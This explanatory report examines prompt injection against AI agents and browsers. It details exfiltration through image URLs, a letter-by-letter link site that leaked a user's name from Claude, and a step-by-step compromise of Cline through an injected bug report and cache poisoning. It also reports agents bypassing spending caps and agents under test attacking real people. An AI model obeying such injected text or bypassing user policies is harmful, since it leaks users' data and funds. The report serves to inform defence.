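The day after Atlas came out, Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and explained what users could do about it. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reproduces most of the statement. Users had to decide whether to let the agent into their accounts. Stuckey recommended a "logged out mode" for tasks that didn't require account access, and otherwise advised users to give the agent narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He said that adding ingredients to a shopping basket was generally safer than asking the agent to review all one's emails and do whatever was needed.

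Atlas also had a "watch mode", which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked at something else. Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, and both times the agent kept running after he switched to another program. He thought it was unfair to leave such security decisions to users.

Stuckey compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn to use computers responsibly. Willison doubted that the average person ever learned to, and gave more credit to the limits that phones place on apps, a view that the history of virus scanners supports.

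Google warns in its help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that a prompt injection could make Spark post private information on a public website, send the user's emails to an outside service or install compromised software. Google says its safeguards don't guarantee protection, and that "active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk".

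Google's advice to Spark users conflicts with the purpose of the product. People want an assistant that works while they do something else, but Google warns that users may be unable to stop a scheduled task that goes wrong while they are offline. It also tells them to avoid tasks involving sensitive information, yet its first example of a use for Spark is decluttering an inbox, and most inboxes contain some.

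Google has also put some protections outside the model. It says that, for business customers, Spark runs each task on a fresh, isolated virtual machine, has no direct access to the user's passwords and sends its traffic through a gateway that checks for data leaks. Like a browser's sandbox, these protections can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for the task, such as access to Gmail.

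### Leaks that researchers demonstrated

Most of the known attacks on these products are demonstrations. In January 2026 researchers showed that one malicious email could make the assistant in Superhuman, an email app, leak the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail. Superhuman let its assistant display images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms, a service that saves any data that arrives in a web address. The assistant put the contents of the emails into a web address for the attacker's form and tried to load it as an image, which sent the data to the form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

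In May, researchers found a similar way to get files out of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and when the user opened such a message, an image in it could send the attacker download links for the user's files.

Anthropic had a stricter rule for Claude's chat assistant, which could open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already opened. An attacker therefore couldn't tell Claude to add a secret to an address. Ayush Paul got around this with a website that offered a link for every letter of the alphabet, then another set of links on each page that followed. He used the site to tell Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name, and he could read the name from the sequence of pages Claude opened. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic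 has since stopped Claude from following links on pages it has opened.

The Norwegian researcher Håkon Måløy showed in July that an injection can also spread by itself. Suppose a consultant asks Copilot in Microsoft Word to draft a report from several documents, one of which contains hidden instructions. Copilot may follow them, change the report and copy the instructions into it. If a colleague then uses the report as a source, Copilot may do the same to the colleague's document, even though the colleague never had the original one. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix before Måløy published, but Willison reported that no fix yet covered the whole class of attack.

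Other demonstrations had physical or financial effects. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini open the windows and turn on the boiler in a victim's apartment. In tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies in order to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

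### Attacks on real targets

The clearest case of a real attacker using prompt injection against a coding agent is the compromise of Cline, a popular programming tool. Cline's developers had set up Claude Code to sort the bug reports that anyone could post on the project's GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how an outsider could take over Cline's releases:

1. The attacker posts a bug report whose title tells Claude to install a certain package before it continues. Claude installs it, and the package runs the attacker's code.
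2. The sorting job has no access to the keys for publishing Cline. But it shares a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that builds Cline's nightly release. The attacker's code fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the old files, and then puts malicious ones in their place.
3. The release job loads the malicious files, which steal the publishing keys.

Khan reported the problem privately, but Cline didn't act quickly enough. An anonymous attacker exploited the flaw to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline withdrew that version. The attacker could have included something much worse, and this restraint limited the damage more than Cline's defences did.

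In another real attack, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts in mid-2026 by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to new email addresses. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the hackers didn't need a trick. Meta had let the bot skip the usual account recovery checks.

The attackers have also included a cloud company and AI agents under test. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought data from their users' computers, an anti-abuse measure, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents it was testing in July, with some safeguards off, had attacked real people and organisations on the internet. One agent hid a prompt injection in a GitHub bug report to target other people's coding agents. The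 institute said the attacks had failed and it knew of no resulting harm.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. The security company Check Point found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Detections do not measure successful attacks, and some of the rise may come from better detection.

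Counts of incidents can also mislead, because a researcher's demonstration can count the same as a theft. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classified the Atlas flaw as an incident rather than a hazard because the vulnerability existed and somebody could exploit it (*Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks*, 2025).

Nobody seems to have published a total of the money people have lost to prompt injection. Known losses are small given how widely people use agents. But a victim whose agent leaked an email may never find out, and a company that does find out may not disclose it.

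### Mistaking luck for safety

In December 2025, Johann Rehberger, who later broke Claude Code's auto mode, argued that companies kept deploying LLM agents because of "normalisation of deviance". He borrowed the term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen that cold weather damaged the seals in the shuttle's rockets, but managers kept excusing the problem because earlier flights had returned safely.

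Rehberger argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that AI companies are repeating this mistake. They know that a model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence it, yet they let that output trigger important actions. Usually nothing bad happens, so they gradually remove human checks. Competition encourages each shortcut, and people eventually forget why the checks existed. Willison (2025), under the same title, quotes Rehberger as writing that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

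The Challenger accident happened on the space shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it could not rule out a serious risk, and neither could Estonia's 15 elections without a known theft. Agents have run far more often than the shuttle flew, so their record is better evidence that an ordinary session is safe. But attackers, unlike the cold weather that affected Challenger's seals, can study their target and change their methods overnight. Years of safe use while few criminals were attacking agents are therefore weak evidence of what will happen once many try.

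Rehberger's account fits some companies better than others. OpenAI and Google plainly told customers about the risk, so they can't have mistaken a lack of attacks for security. They accepted a known risk and left users to manage much of it. Anthropic removed a human check when it made auto mode the default, but it had tested the replacement and found that people approved most of the dangerous commands. The account fits Cline better, because its developers let strangers' text reach an agent that could run commands and were slow to act on a specific warning.

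### The disaster Willison predicted

In January 2026 Willison predicted "a Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison, 2026). He explained that many people, including him, were giving these agents almost complete control of their computers and felt safer each time nothing went wrong. He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he had been wrong every time.

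In May, Willison still hadn't seen the disaster he had predicted, and he named Gemini Spark as a top candidate to cause one. In August he repeated the prediction and said he would dearly like to be wrong. By early December, no known attack on coding agents had done damage on that scale. The Cline attack began with a prompt injection, as he had expected, and ended in a compromised release, but its consequences were smaller than he had predicted.

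His repeated misses suggest that he misjudged the timing. They are weaker evidence against his view that the agents are vulnerable, because he bases it on attacks that researchers have carried out. Most likely, criminals have had easier ways to make money, and better models have made simple injections less rewarding.

Willison himself gives the best argument for using coding agents anyway. By January he was writing less than 10% of his code by hand, and he said the same was true of many other expert programmers. He quoted Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, who gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a problem and in an hour got roughly what her team had built the year before. She added that the result was an imperfect toy version. *November Inflection* (2026) includes a programmer's account of writing his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades.

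Benefits like these can outweigh a considerable risk, but many people use the same few agents, so one attack could hit all of them at once. Suppose that each programmer who uses an agent saves $10,000 worth of time a year, and that once every ten years a single attack costs each of them $100,000. Over a decade they gain nothing, but in nine years out of ten they see only the savings. The benefits of coding agents have probably exceeded the known losses so far, but that would be likely after a few years even if a later attack were to wipe out the gains.

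### Advice, restrictions and liability

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with advice rather than a ban, and questioned only those uses where the remaining risk would be unacceptable. The research firm Gartner went further in December 2025, advising companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Companies don't have to follow this advice, but those that do can enforce a ban among their own staff.

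By contrast, Anthropic's Cat Wu said in mid-2026 that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. Anthropic has an interest in showing confidence in its product, but its staff are also exposing their own work to the risk.

Where people live also affects which agents they can use. In July Google still excluded the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria from Spark, according to *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026). This restriction by Google doesn't show that regulators in those places had banned the product.

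For banks, the important question may be who pays when an agent fails. Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, which sells an agent platform, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" and that banks stay accountable for their agents (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). This position suits vendors, but if regulators and courts agree with him, banks will have a strong reason to limit what their agents can do.
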